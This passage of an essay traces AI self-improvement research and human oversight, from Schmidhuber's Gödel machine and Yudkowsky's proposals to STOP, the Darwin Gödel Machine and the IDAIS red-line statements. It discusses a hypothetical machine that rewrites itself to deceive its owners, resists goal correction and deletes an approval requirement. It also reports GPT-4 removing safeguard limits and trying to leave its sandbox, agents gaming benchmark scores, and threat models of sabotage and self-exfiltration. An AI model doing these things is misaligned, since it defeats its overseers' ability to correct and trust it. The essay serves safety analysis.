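The gate can also check proofs quickly, because the machine can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so a false step can't get in. Finding the proofs is much harder. Schmidhuber's initial method runs every possible proof-writing program for a share of the time that depends on the program's length. If the shortest program that works has 30 instructions, each chosen from a list of ten, the search takes about $10^{30}$ times as long as running that program alone. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would need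 more than 30,000 years for every step of the successful program. The machine could improve its own search, but first it would have to find a proof that the improvement was worthwhile. Yampolskiy judged that this kind of search was not feasible in practice.

The machine could also never make some good changes. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must ignore an improvement whose value it can't prove, even if it has unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber thought this shouldn't worry people, because they couldn't do much with such a change either. But people often adopt a change after trying it out, without proof, and Schmidhuber and his EXPAI colleagues later recommended the same approach for self-improving systems.

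### What the proof leaves to its authors

If the axioms are true, a rewrite that passes the proof gate raises expected utility. People still have to write the axioms and choose the utility function. Schmidhuber's stated aim was to remove the need for human effort, so his design has no later point at which a person approves anything.

One of his sample axioms adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever a certain signal arrives from outside. Suppose its owners send that signal each time it does good work. One rewrite would improve its work enough to earn 100 more signals, worth 300. Another would make it so good at deceiving its owners that they would send 1,000 more, worth 3,000. If the machine can prove both figures, it will correctly prove that the deceptive rewrite earns more reward and adopt it.

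Yudkowsky described this kind of failure in 2004. He wrote that programmers could wipe out humanity by building an AI that improves itself with near-certain deductions and keeps its goal intact, without understanding how to choose a goal that does what they think it does. Better proofs would then only make the AI pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

The proof gate would also make such a mistake hard to correct. A Gödel machine may change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If programmers proposed to stop rewarding deception, the machine would calculate how much reward it would lose and would normally reject the change. On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), Steve Omohundro predicts more generally that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. This protection is useful if an AI has the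 right goals, but it makes the wrong goals harder to correct.

The machine could also change the gate itself. Schmidhuber noted that if the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher as a waste of time. It could delete a requirement to wait for human approval in the same way, unless the requirement was built into hardware or the utility function gave approval some value. In the second case, programmers would have to define approval well enough that the machine gained nothing by tricking them into giving it.

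Logic sets a limit on how far the machine can vouch for its successors. Yampolskiy cited Löb's theorem, which concerns a formal system that proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true". The theorem says that such a system can already prove $P$:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P,$$

where $T$ is the system and $\Box P$ means that $T$ can prove $P$. A system that proved this for every statement could therefore prove false ones, such as $0 = 1$. So a consistent AI can't prove in general that everything it proves is true, and it has the same difficulty with a successor that uses the same axioms. Schmidhuber's main theorem simply assumes that the axioms are consistent. Somebody outside the machine has to decide whether to believe that.

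### How Yudkowsky's emphasis changed

In *Creating Friendly AI: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures* (2001), Yudkowsky was already concerned with the AI's goals, but he also relied on programmers to supervise it as it grew.

By 2004 Yudkowsky instead described the technical side of the task as giving the AI an invariant, something in its goals that would stay the same through every self-modification. He called keeping such an invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and thought it was harder to find one that wouldn't destroy humanity. His candidate was coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

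Programmers had a smaller part in this plan. If a young AI's predictions of what people would want became too chaotic, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. The AI's uncertainty about a question triggered these steps, whereas the 2001 counter had responded to the amount of change.

Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure the theory would require one. A judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have begun to doubt whether slavery should end. Reviewers of an AI's changes could make the same kind of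 mistake, and giving them more time wouldn't correct it.

His general rule was to trust nothing until it had been seen to work better than the programmers did. He thought that before irrevocably starting an AI, they should verify that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. This almost reverses the arrangement of 2001, when people were to catch the AI's mistakes. It is also difficult to measure. If the programmers planted 100 faults in a copy of the AI, and it caught 95 while they caught 60, that would show only that it was better at finding the kinds of fault they had thought of.

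The 2006 chapter went further and gave the AI both halves of the chip engineers' work. It also gave a reason to expect the AI to cooperate. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Likewise, an AI that can rewrite its goals needn't want to rewrite them. On this view, the main danger is an accidental change, and careful proof protects against accidents better than occasional review by a programmer.

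The two objections to human review probably explain much of this change, since proof would work even if the edits were numerous and hard to understand. But the methods were still missing in 2014, when MIRI quoted a 2010 Air Force report saying that only relatively low levels of autonomy could be certified without suitable verification methods. MIRI added that an AI acting on its own in arbitrary domains looked particularly difficult to verify.

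## 2023 to 2026: programs that do rewrite their own code

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that use large language models to edit the programs' own source code. These programs are far weaker than the seed AI Yudkowsky imagined, and most change only the code around a language model, not the model itself. But many of the changes are on record, and some have gone wrong, so people can now check a few of the old predictions about gates and logs.

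### The Self-Taught Optimizer

A language model often does better when ordinary code calls it several times, checks the answers and keeps the best one. Programmers call such code scaffolding. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite its own scaffolding. Their starting program took a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asked GPT-4 for better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. They then gave the program its own code to improve. If $I_t$ is the program after $t$ rounds and $L$ is the language model, then

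$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L),$$

where $\hat{u}$ scores a program by how well it improves solutions to a set of test problems.

After four rounds on one puzzle, an improved program also beat the original on five problems it had never worked on. On random logic problems the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a problem about where to place facilities it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance got worse. Zelikman and colleagues didn't consider this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 never changed.

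Their results also bear on Yudkowsky's worry that a program might delete a safeguard without having any harmful goal. They first wrote limits on the use of the model into the starting program, but GPT-4 often removed them when it revised the code, for "simplification". In a separate test, 0.42% of 10,000 revisions tried to run code outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do. A written warning in the code did not lower the rate. At that rate, a program that revised itself 1,000 times would try this about four times.

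### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could accept only rewrites that it had proved useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tests its rewrites instead. The program, built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, changes its own code, tries the new version on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of working versions to build on.

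It starts with one simple agent, a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic. One tool ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
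3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and promising versions attempt more.

A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent. The program chooses parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and versions with few working offspring. If a version solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working offspring, its weight is

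$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

A version that solves half its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no offspring gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to try the weaker version next. Two of the best final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

Many of the improvements were things a human programmer might have added. The program added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage of text. It also changed its code to try again if its first answer was empty or changed only the tests, and later to produce several solutions and have a model choose among them.

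### What improved and what stayed fixed

Zhang and colleagues used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which contains real faults in open-source Python software, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in six programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot set. The researchers also ran weaker variants of the program to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table are for a smaller selection of tasks.

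| Variant | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot selection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The parent is always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the best evidence on whether the improvement was recursive. When the starting agent made every edit, the score on SWE-bench Verified still rose by 19 points, and letting improved versions do the editing added another 11. So perhaps a third of the gain came from the program getting better at improving itself, though one comparison can't establish the share precisely. Some of the gain may also come from extra computing, since the better agents generally cost more to run.

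OpenAI, which introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, said after an audit in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. These faults cast more doubt on the 50% score than on the improvement, because the first and last agents used the same model on the same kind of task. Extra attempts could still have given the model more chances to recall an answer. But recall is less likely to explain the whole improvement, because scores also rose on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues thought was less likely to appear in training data.

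The program could change its tools, its instructions to the model and the order of its steps. It could not change the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) or the code that managed the archive and chose parents. Zhang and colleagues hope that later systems will retrain their own models, but left this out because of the computing it would need. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore resembles human culture, Yudkowsky's example of weak self-improvement.

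### Who looked at the changes

Every version ran in a sandbox with a strict time limit and restricted network access. Zhang and colleagues monitored the scores and code changes, and didn't use any of the agents on real software. The archive recorded which version each agent came from and exactly which lines had changed, so the researchers could return to an earlier version.

Sakana AI's summary for general readers, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes the experiments as "under human supervision". The paper itself describes "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention". Both descriptions can be true if supervision meant watching the experiments. The published procedure automatically adds each working version to the archive, without a person approving it first. The system ran in a sandbox with its changes logged, and people reviewed them afterwards.

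In a side experiment, some versions of the program raised their scores without doing the task. The readable record of code changes showed how they had done it. Review after the fact was enough here because the versions could do little outside their sandbox.

People outside the project can use the record too. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) uses the published logs of six runs, including runs of the weaker variants, to recover each agent's parent, the proposal that led to the change, and the result on each task. An outside inspector could therefore find out what changed and the stated reason for it, which is a large part of comprehension.

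The archive still records much less than Yudkowsky's flight recorder would. Zhang and colleagues used a setting that makes the models' output partly random, and they accessed the models over the internet on other companies' computers, so anyone who repeated the run would get different edits. The archive preserves the code and the logs, like the version-control system Yudkowsky recommended to projects with little money, but nobody can use it to reconstruct what happened inside the model when it produced an edit.

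### Later systems leave less fixed

Other designs let the program change more, which generally makes review harder. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent changes its own code while running. It uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory. The file on disk can stay the same, so a log that tracks only saved files could miss the change. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, alters its tools in the middle of a task, with no obvious point for a person to review the change.

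*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a program that makes fuller use of the archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. The newer program can also base an edit on an agent's attempts at several tasks, or on how an agent from another line handled the same task. This gives the model more to learn from, but a reviewer has to read more logs to find out why an edit was made.

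*Hyperagents* (2026) challenges the original design's assumption that getting better at coding also makes an agent better at improving itself. That may hold for a coding agent but not for one that does other work. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in a single program, and it can edit both.

A self-modifying system can also change the test used to score it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its agents and the evaluators that score them together. There is good reason to update a test, since a fixed one eventually becomes too easy or stops measuring what people care about. But a rising score then means little by itself, because the test may have changed. Reviewers would have to check changes to the test at least as carefully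 as changes to the agent.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the field by who checks each improvement. In some systems a person reviews every change, in others an automatic signal determines which changes are accepted and people audit the results, and in a few nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the papers they surveyed belong to the second group, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine. They warn that the most advanced work happens inside AI companies, where outsiders see only what the companies publish.

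One system in the survey, SHARP, restricts self-modification to keep it reviewable. It improves agents that trade on financial markets, but it can change only a structured set of written rules, so people can compare the old and new rules and reverse a change. The SHARP paper argues that in a noisy market, a program free to rewrite all its instructions couldn't tell a flaw in its reasoning from bad luck. The restriction is similar to the idea that reviewers should accept only the kinds of code they know how to check, and it may improve the results as well as the oversight.

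The A-Evolve-Training system spent several weeks training a language model with 30 billion weights without human intervention. Over four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and methods, started the training runs, and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising without any improvement on the outside measure, so it changed how it selected candidates. People had chosen the goal and the range of methods it could try. They could easily have required human approval between rounds, but a reviewer would then have had to judge a new set of weights.

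### How stable the gains are

Self-modification often breaks the program. Only 51.3% of the versions that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench Verified could still edit code, so it discarded almost half of them, much as Eurisko discarded heuristics that crashed. Final scores still varied little between runs, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three runs on Polyglot. The archive probably explains much of this consistency, because a bad edit ends only one line of descent.

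The improved code raised scores less reliably when Zhang and colleagues paired it with other models. The agent developed on the Polyglot benchmark with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 32.0% to 33.3%.

Systems that learn by writing notes to themselves have shown smaller and less stable gains. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on web browser tasks. After each task, a language model writes down a lesson for the agent to consult later, but the agent doesn't edit code. Ye and colleagues ran every experiment three times, whereas earlier studies had usually reported one run. The lessons made results more variable in 17 of 24 comparisons. For one group of tasks, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points.

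The order of the tasks mattered even more. In the usual order, which happens to start with easier tasks, the better method raised the average success rate on one benchmark by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The method can turn an early mistake into a lesson that hurts its performance on later tasks.

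The lessons were in plain English, so Ye and colleagues read them to find out what went wrong. Some lessons recommended methods the agent couldn't use in a browser. Giving the model that wrote the lessons clearer information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the lost performance. The rest of the loss is still unexplained, even though anyone can read every lesson. Ye and colleagues want better ways for people to find and correct wrong lessons, which would amount to a human check on this kind of self-modification.

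Changes to a model's weights can be unstable too. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Lin in which repeated training on programming tasks first raised a model's success rate and then made it collapse, sometimes nearly to zero. The tests were sound and automatic, so faulty scoring didn't cause the collapse. A gate based only on results from the early rounds would have let the training continue.

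### Why small systems are easier to review

The Darwin Gödel Machine was slow enough for one person to follow. It took about two weeks and $22,000 to produce 80 new versions, or fewer than six a day. A reviewer who spent an hour on each would finish in two working weeks. At this pace, Yudkowsky's counter would take 24 years to reach its limit of 50,000 improvements. But the pace depended on the cost and speed of the language models, and both are likely to improve, so the objection that changes will come too fast to read remains untested.

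Reviewers could also learn only a limited amount about an agent's performance by reading its code. The best agent's code raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. The difference came from the models, so nobody could have found it by reading the Python. If a future system also changed its weights, reviewers would learn even less of what mattered from its code.

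The log worked well for catching crude shortcuts, which remained visible in the code. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, so they could not learn whether a log would expose a program that understood its reviewers and wrote its edits to look harmless. They also could not tell from the shortcuts they found how many they had missed.

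## 2024 to 2026: the call for explicit human approval, and what approval means

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without a person's explicit prior approval. This rule might have forbidden the Darwin Gödel Machine, described in 2025, which automatically kept changes to its own code that worked. But the scientists didn't define approval, which could mean anything from signing a budget to reviewing the code line by line.

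### The Beijing statement

The scientists met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started in October 2023. At the first meeting, in England, the participants asked for "clear red lines" and said that if an AI system crossed one, people must immediately shut down the system and all its copies. Their statement, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), did not list the red lines.

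A second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out five red lines. Four concern AI systems that seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out highly damaging cyberattacks, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross another line. Under the fifth, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so the rule also applies to an AI that builds a successor without changing its own code.

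Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, signed the statement. IDAIS also lists Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, as signatories. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Neither the signatures nor the officials' reported enthusiasm committed a government or a company to anything.

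The signatories wanted governments to enforce the lines. Countries would register AI models and training runs above certain sizes, and a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems wouldn't cross a line, for example with experiments or mathematical proofs.

The rule would have forbidden little in March 2024. People at AI companies chose the methods and started the training runs, so ordinary model-building had human approval and a lot of human assistance. The Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023, in which GPT-4 rewrote the code that called it, is harder to judge. The researchers set up and started the experiment but didn't approve each rewrite. They would have complied with the rule if starting the experiment counts as approval. If "AI system" means only GPT-4, the rule wouldn't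 apply, because GPT-4 never changed.

### What the later meetings kept

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, kept the red lines and added detail about who should check them. Gardels reprinted its recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The meeting also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a line. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm. States could then require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training.

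This proposal is more definite than the Beijing statement's, because it has a trigger and a reviewer from outside the company. But the experts would approve an argument about a whole system, and an AI could make thousands of changes between one safety case and the next. The participants also said only that states "could" require this approval.

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception. IDAIS reports that participants pointed to AI systems that had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Deception matters for approval because a reviewer misled by an AI hasn't agreed to what the AI is actually doing.

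The fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, dealt mainly with cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a warning that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. The signatories mentioned loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI as one of the challenges ahead. Self-improvement had been the first red line in 2024, but the London meeting gave priority to more immediate dangers.

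Public statements in China have moved closer to the scientists' concerns. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, Zheng Nanning warned the 2025 World AI Conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. He had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech at a later World AI Conference. Commentators in DigiChina's *Forum* thought it unclear whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean, since an essay in the party's main theory journal had used "human control" broadly enough to include preserving human judgement. Neither warning would require a person to approve each improvement. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reported a separate appeal for governments to put red lines in place by the end of 2026.

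### One signature or thousands

Suppose a research director approves a six-month project in which AI agents work on a company's next model, and the agents make 20,000 changes to its code. On a loose reading of the Beijing rule, the director has approved all of them. On a strict reading, each change needs its own approval. At five minutes each, the approvals would take one person about ten months of full-time work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment would have needed one approval on the loose reading and at least 80 on the strict one.

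Under the loose reading, companies would have to change very little, since they already approve their own projects. It would still forbid an AI to start improving itself without approval, as Sotala and Yampolskiy thought an AGI might. The strict reading raises the problem of speed. A compromise would be to approve a project with limits on how long it runs, how much computing it uses and which parts of the system agents may change, and to require new approval for anything beyond those limits. Yudkowsky's 2001 counter similarly limited the number of improvements.

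"Improve itself" is just as open to interpretation. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list six technical meanings of self-improvement. These range from ordinary training, in which a model's weights change to fit its data, to a system that designs its own successors. Models that write their own training examples or grade their own answers fall in between, and both techniques are now standard in building leading models. If these count as self-improvement, the rule covers nearly every new model, and only the loose reading is practical.

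The rule also doesn't specify which human has to approve. Approval could come from an engineer, a chief executive, a regulator, or a stranger who downloads a free model and tells it to improve itself. Even a rogue employee who secretly ordered an AI to build a more dangerous one would satisfy the rule as worded. The Venice proposal for independent experts avoids this problem, at least for the most capable models.

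"Assistance" is the least discussed word in the rule, but it could be the most demanding, because a person can approve work without doing any of it. If assistance means doing a real share of the research, the rule forbids full automation even when everyone involved consents and understands the changes. If it means supplying the computers and starting the run, it adds almost nothing to approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine received only this second kind of assistance.

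### The four "bare minimum" measures

The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, held a two-day workshop on the subject with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of the workshop, noted that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear" and that there had been little analysis of the risks the rule was meant to prevent. It paraphrased the rule in one place as saying that no AI should be "able" to improve itself without approval, and in another that no AI should be "allowed" to. A company can meet the "allowed" version with a policy, but to meet the "able" version it needs barriers that would stop an AI that ignored the policy.

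By then, according to Clymer and colleagues, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had safety policies that covered risks from autonomous AI improvement. Naming a risk in a policy is a much weaker commitment than promising that a person will approve each improvement.

They proposed four measures for leading AI companies and two thresholds by which the measures should be in place, but they did not define approval.

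| Measure | Deadline | Risk | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how AI systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe | Threshold One | Sabotage of safety work | AI agents plant harmful goals in training data, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report another AI's bad behaviour |
| Detect serious misuse of computing by the company's own AI agents | Threshold One | Unauthorised use of AI inside the company | Agents use computing meant for experiments to study how to evade monitoring, or secretly take over servers |
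| Quickly tell the home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research | Threshold Two | Safety measures and governments fall behind | Abilities grow quickly inside a company while officials test only the models it is about to release |
| Secure critical AI software against theft by people or by AI systems | Threshold Two | Dangerous abilities spread | An AI copies itself out and keeps improving, or thieves use stolen software to build stronger systems |

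A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its researchers and software engineers. That can happen earlier than the name suggests. Suppose agents multiply a company's output by $m$, and output grows with the number of staff $N$ as $N^{\lambda}$. Giving up the agents is the greater loss when

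$$m\left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^{\lambda} > N^{\lambda}, \quad \text{that is, when } m > 2^{\lambda}.$$

If half the staff would do half the work, $\lambda$ is 1 and the agents must more than double output. But researchers often duplicate or wait for one another's work, which lowers $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a gain of about 41% is enough.

Threshold Two is the point where AI agents can quickly (for example, within a year) improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic levels of ability. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training, and help from no more than a handful of people with general technical skills. Those few people could approve and assist with everything the agents did, so a project could be past Threshold Two and still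 satisfy the wording of the Beijing rule.

The paper's thresholds are non-binding "communication tools, not triggers for action". Clymer and colleagues call their accounts of how rapid improvement might happen speculative, and acknowledge that nobody may ever reach Threshold Two, for which they offer no specific measurement. They are also unsure about the effects of AI spreading, which could make attacks easier but could also strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating. Protecting software from the most capable attackers would take years and require far more than leading companies were doing.

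They wrote that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and that if trends held, agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027, which was less than two years away. If Threshold One came at about the same time, a company that started work on the day it read the paper would probably still be late.

### Understanding in place of approval

The first measure comes closest to explaining what approval should involve. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to understand how their models are made, not just know the facts, and not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have compelling grounds to trust those systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Gillian Hadfield had signed the Beijing statement two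 years earlier.

Approval without understanding still has modest benefits, much like those of Yudkowsky's validations. The person approving a change has at least been told that it is coming, can refuse it, and is responsible if it does harm. But the scientists in Beijing presumably wanted approval to separate safe changes from dangerous ones, and an approver who doesn't understand the change can't do that.

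Restricting the duty to "safety-critical details" makes it far more practical. If only one change in a hundred affects safety, the director's 20,000 changes shrink to 200, which one person could review in five weeks at an hour each. But someone has to pick out those 200. A bug in ordinary data-loading code could ruin a safety experiment, and an agent trying to sabotage the experiment would have good reason to put one there. Clymer and colleagues recognised this danger in general terms. They wanted the oversight to withstand agents that try to subvert it, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

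The four measures require companies to understand, detect, disclose and secure. The planned response to suspicious activity is to restrict or shut down the agents involved, but agents that appear to behave don't have to stop and wait for a person's approval. A company could follow all four recommendations and still give its agents standing permission to improve the next model.

### Whether working together is faster

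A reviewer who only approves finished work always adds some delay. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, argue that people should instead take part in the research itself, which they say is both faster and safer than letting AI improve itself. In their proposal, called co-improvement, people build the first system, then work with AI on every stage of research, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors and developing safety methods. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt also wanted "rich human involvement" in self-improvement, but they expected it to slow progress.

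Weston and Foerster give three reasons to expect faster progress when people and AI do research together. First, AI systems can't yet do all of AI research, and their strengths differ from people's, so a mixed team should do better than either alone. Second, past breakthroughs came from combining new data with new methods, such as a large collection of labelled images with a new kind of neural network, and people found these combinations only after many dead ends. Third, AI tends to get better at whatever its makers train it for. Companies worked hard on coding and got AI systems that code well, so they could get good research partners the same way.

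These are arguments, without an experiment that compares mixed teams with AI working alone. A simple model shows what such an experiment would have to measure. Let each attempt at an improvement take AI $t$ days and succeed with probability $p$. If people take part, each attempt takes $h$ days longer and succeeds with probability $q$. With one attempt at a time, the expected time to a success is $t/p$ for AI alone and $(t+h)/q$ for the team, so the team is faster when

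$$\frac{q}{p} > 1 + \frac{h}{t}.$$

Suppose an AI working alone needs five days for each attempt and succeeds once in 20 attempts, while adding a day of human involvement to each attempt raises the success rate to one in ten. The AI alone then takes 100 days on average to succeed, and the team takes 60. If the AI becomes ten times faster but no better at choosing what to try, it takes ten days alone and the team takes 15, because the people still add a day to each attempt.

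The claim about speed is therefore plausible for now, but it will probably weaken as AI gets faster, unless human judgement also becomes more valuable. Scarce computing would strengthen the case for human involvement, because people could think while experiments wait for machines, and choosing a better experiment saves more time than it takes. Part of Weston and Foerster's own case is that AI is not mature enough "yet" to improve itself fully.

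Some evidence also suggests that working with AI doesn't automatically help people. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood the concepts less well than those who didn't, and weren't significantly faster on average. Co-improvement is supposed to make people more capable as well as AI, and these results suggest the opposite can happen, although learning a library is a small part of research and the tools weren't built for the kind of partnership that Weston and Foerster have in mind.

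The safety argument for co-improvement is stronger. People who take part in each step have more chances to notice when something goes wrong than people who see only the result, and they would be providing the "assistance" in the Beijing rule in the fullest sense. But co-improvement doesn't require anyone to keep people involved. Weston and Foerster expect success to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. A company that adopted their approach because it was faster would have a reason to drop it once it became slower.

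### Researchers who doubt that a red line would work

Some people who build these systems expect this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were in universities. A professor predicted that once AI could run whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". A company researcher said that human time, currently a very important constraint on progress, "will drop out" once models can judge their own answers well enough.

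Others gave some support to Weston and Foerster. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

According to Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 researchers named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart in the same paper, count 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk. Despite this concern, the researchers were split on red lines. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

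Programs that rewrite their own code make it hard to decide which changes should need approval. A concrete version of the Beijing rule might require a signature before any large training run. The Darwin Gödel Machine would not have needed one, because it more than doubled its score on one benchmark without training a model. A rule covering every code change would apply to it, but also to routine adjustments that make a program run slightly faster. One interviewee noted that even a compiler optimisation could count as self-improvement.

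Several interviewees doubted that anyone could check compliance. One called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would take an unacceptable amount of surveillance. Others worried that a red line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule misses a lot, but outsiders can see whether people follow it, and nobody has to trust a company's judgement.

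These objections apply more to thresholds of ability than to approval. A rule that requires approval from the start doesn't depend on guessing the level at which AI becomes dangerous, though it must still define an improvement. The interviews also don't establish how researchers view the Beijing rule itself, because Field and colleagues asked about a ban on autonomous copying and improvement only as an optional last question, and mentioned the Beijing wording only when it seemed relevant. They didn't choose the 182 people they invited at random, so the 25 who agreed may not be typical.

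Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far AI research has become automated. Reports leave companies free to adapt but, like logs, don't delay any changes. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. An approval rule would need reports too, because without information from inside, a regulator couldn't find out whether anyone had approved a change or whether that person had read it.

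## 2025 and 2026: how much AI-written AI research people still review

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures, together with measurements from open-source projects, support the old objection that people can't review changes fast enough. They give less evidence on whether people would understand the changes if they had the time.

### Who writes the code

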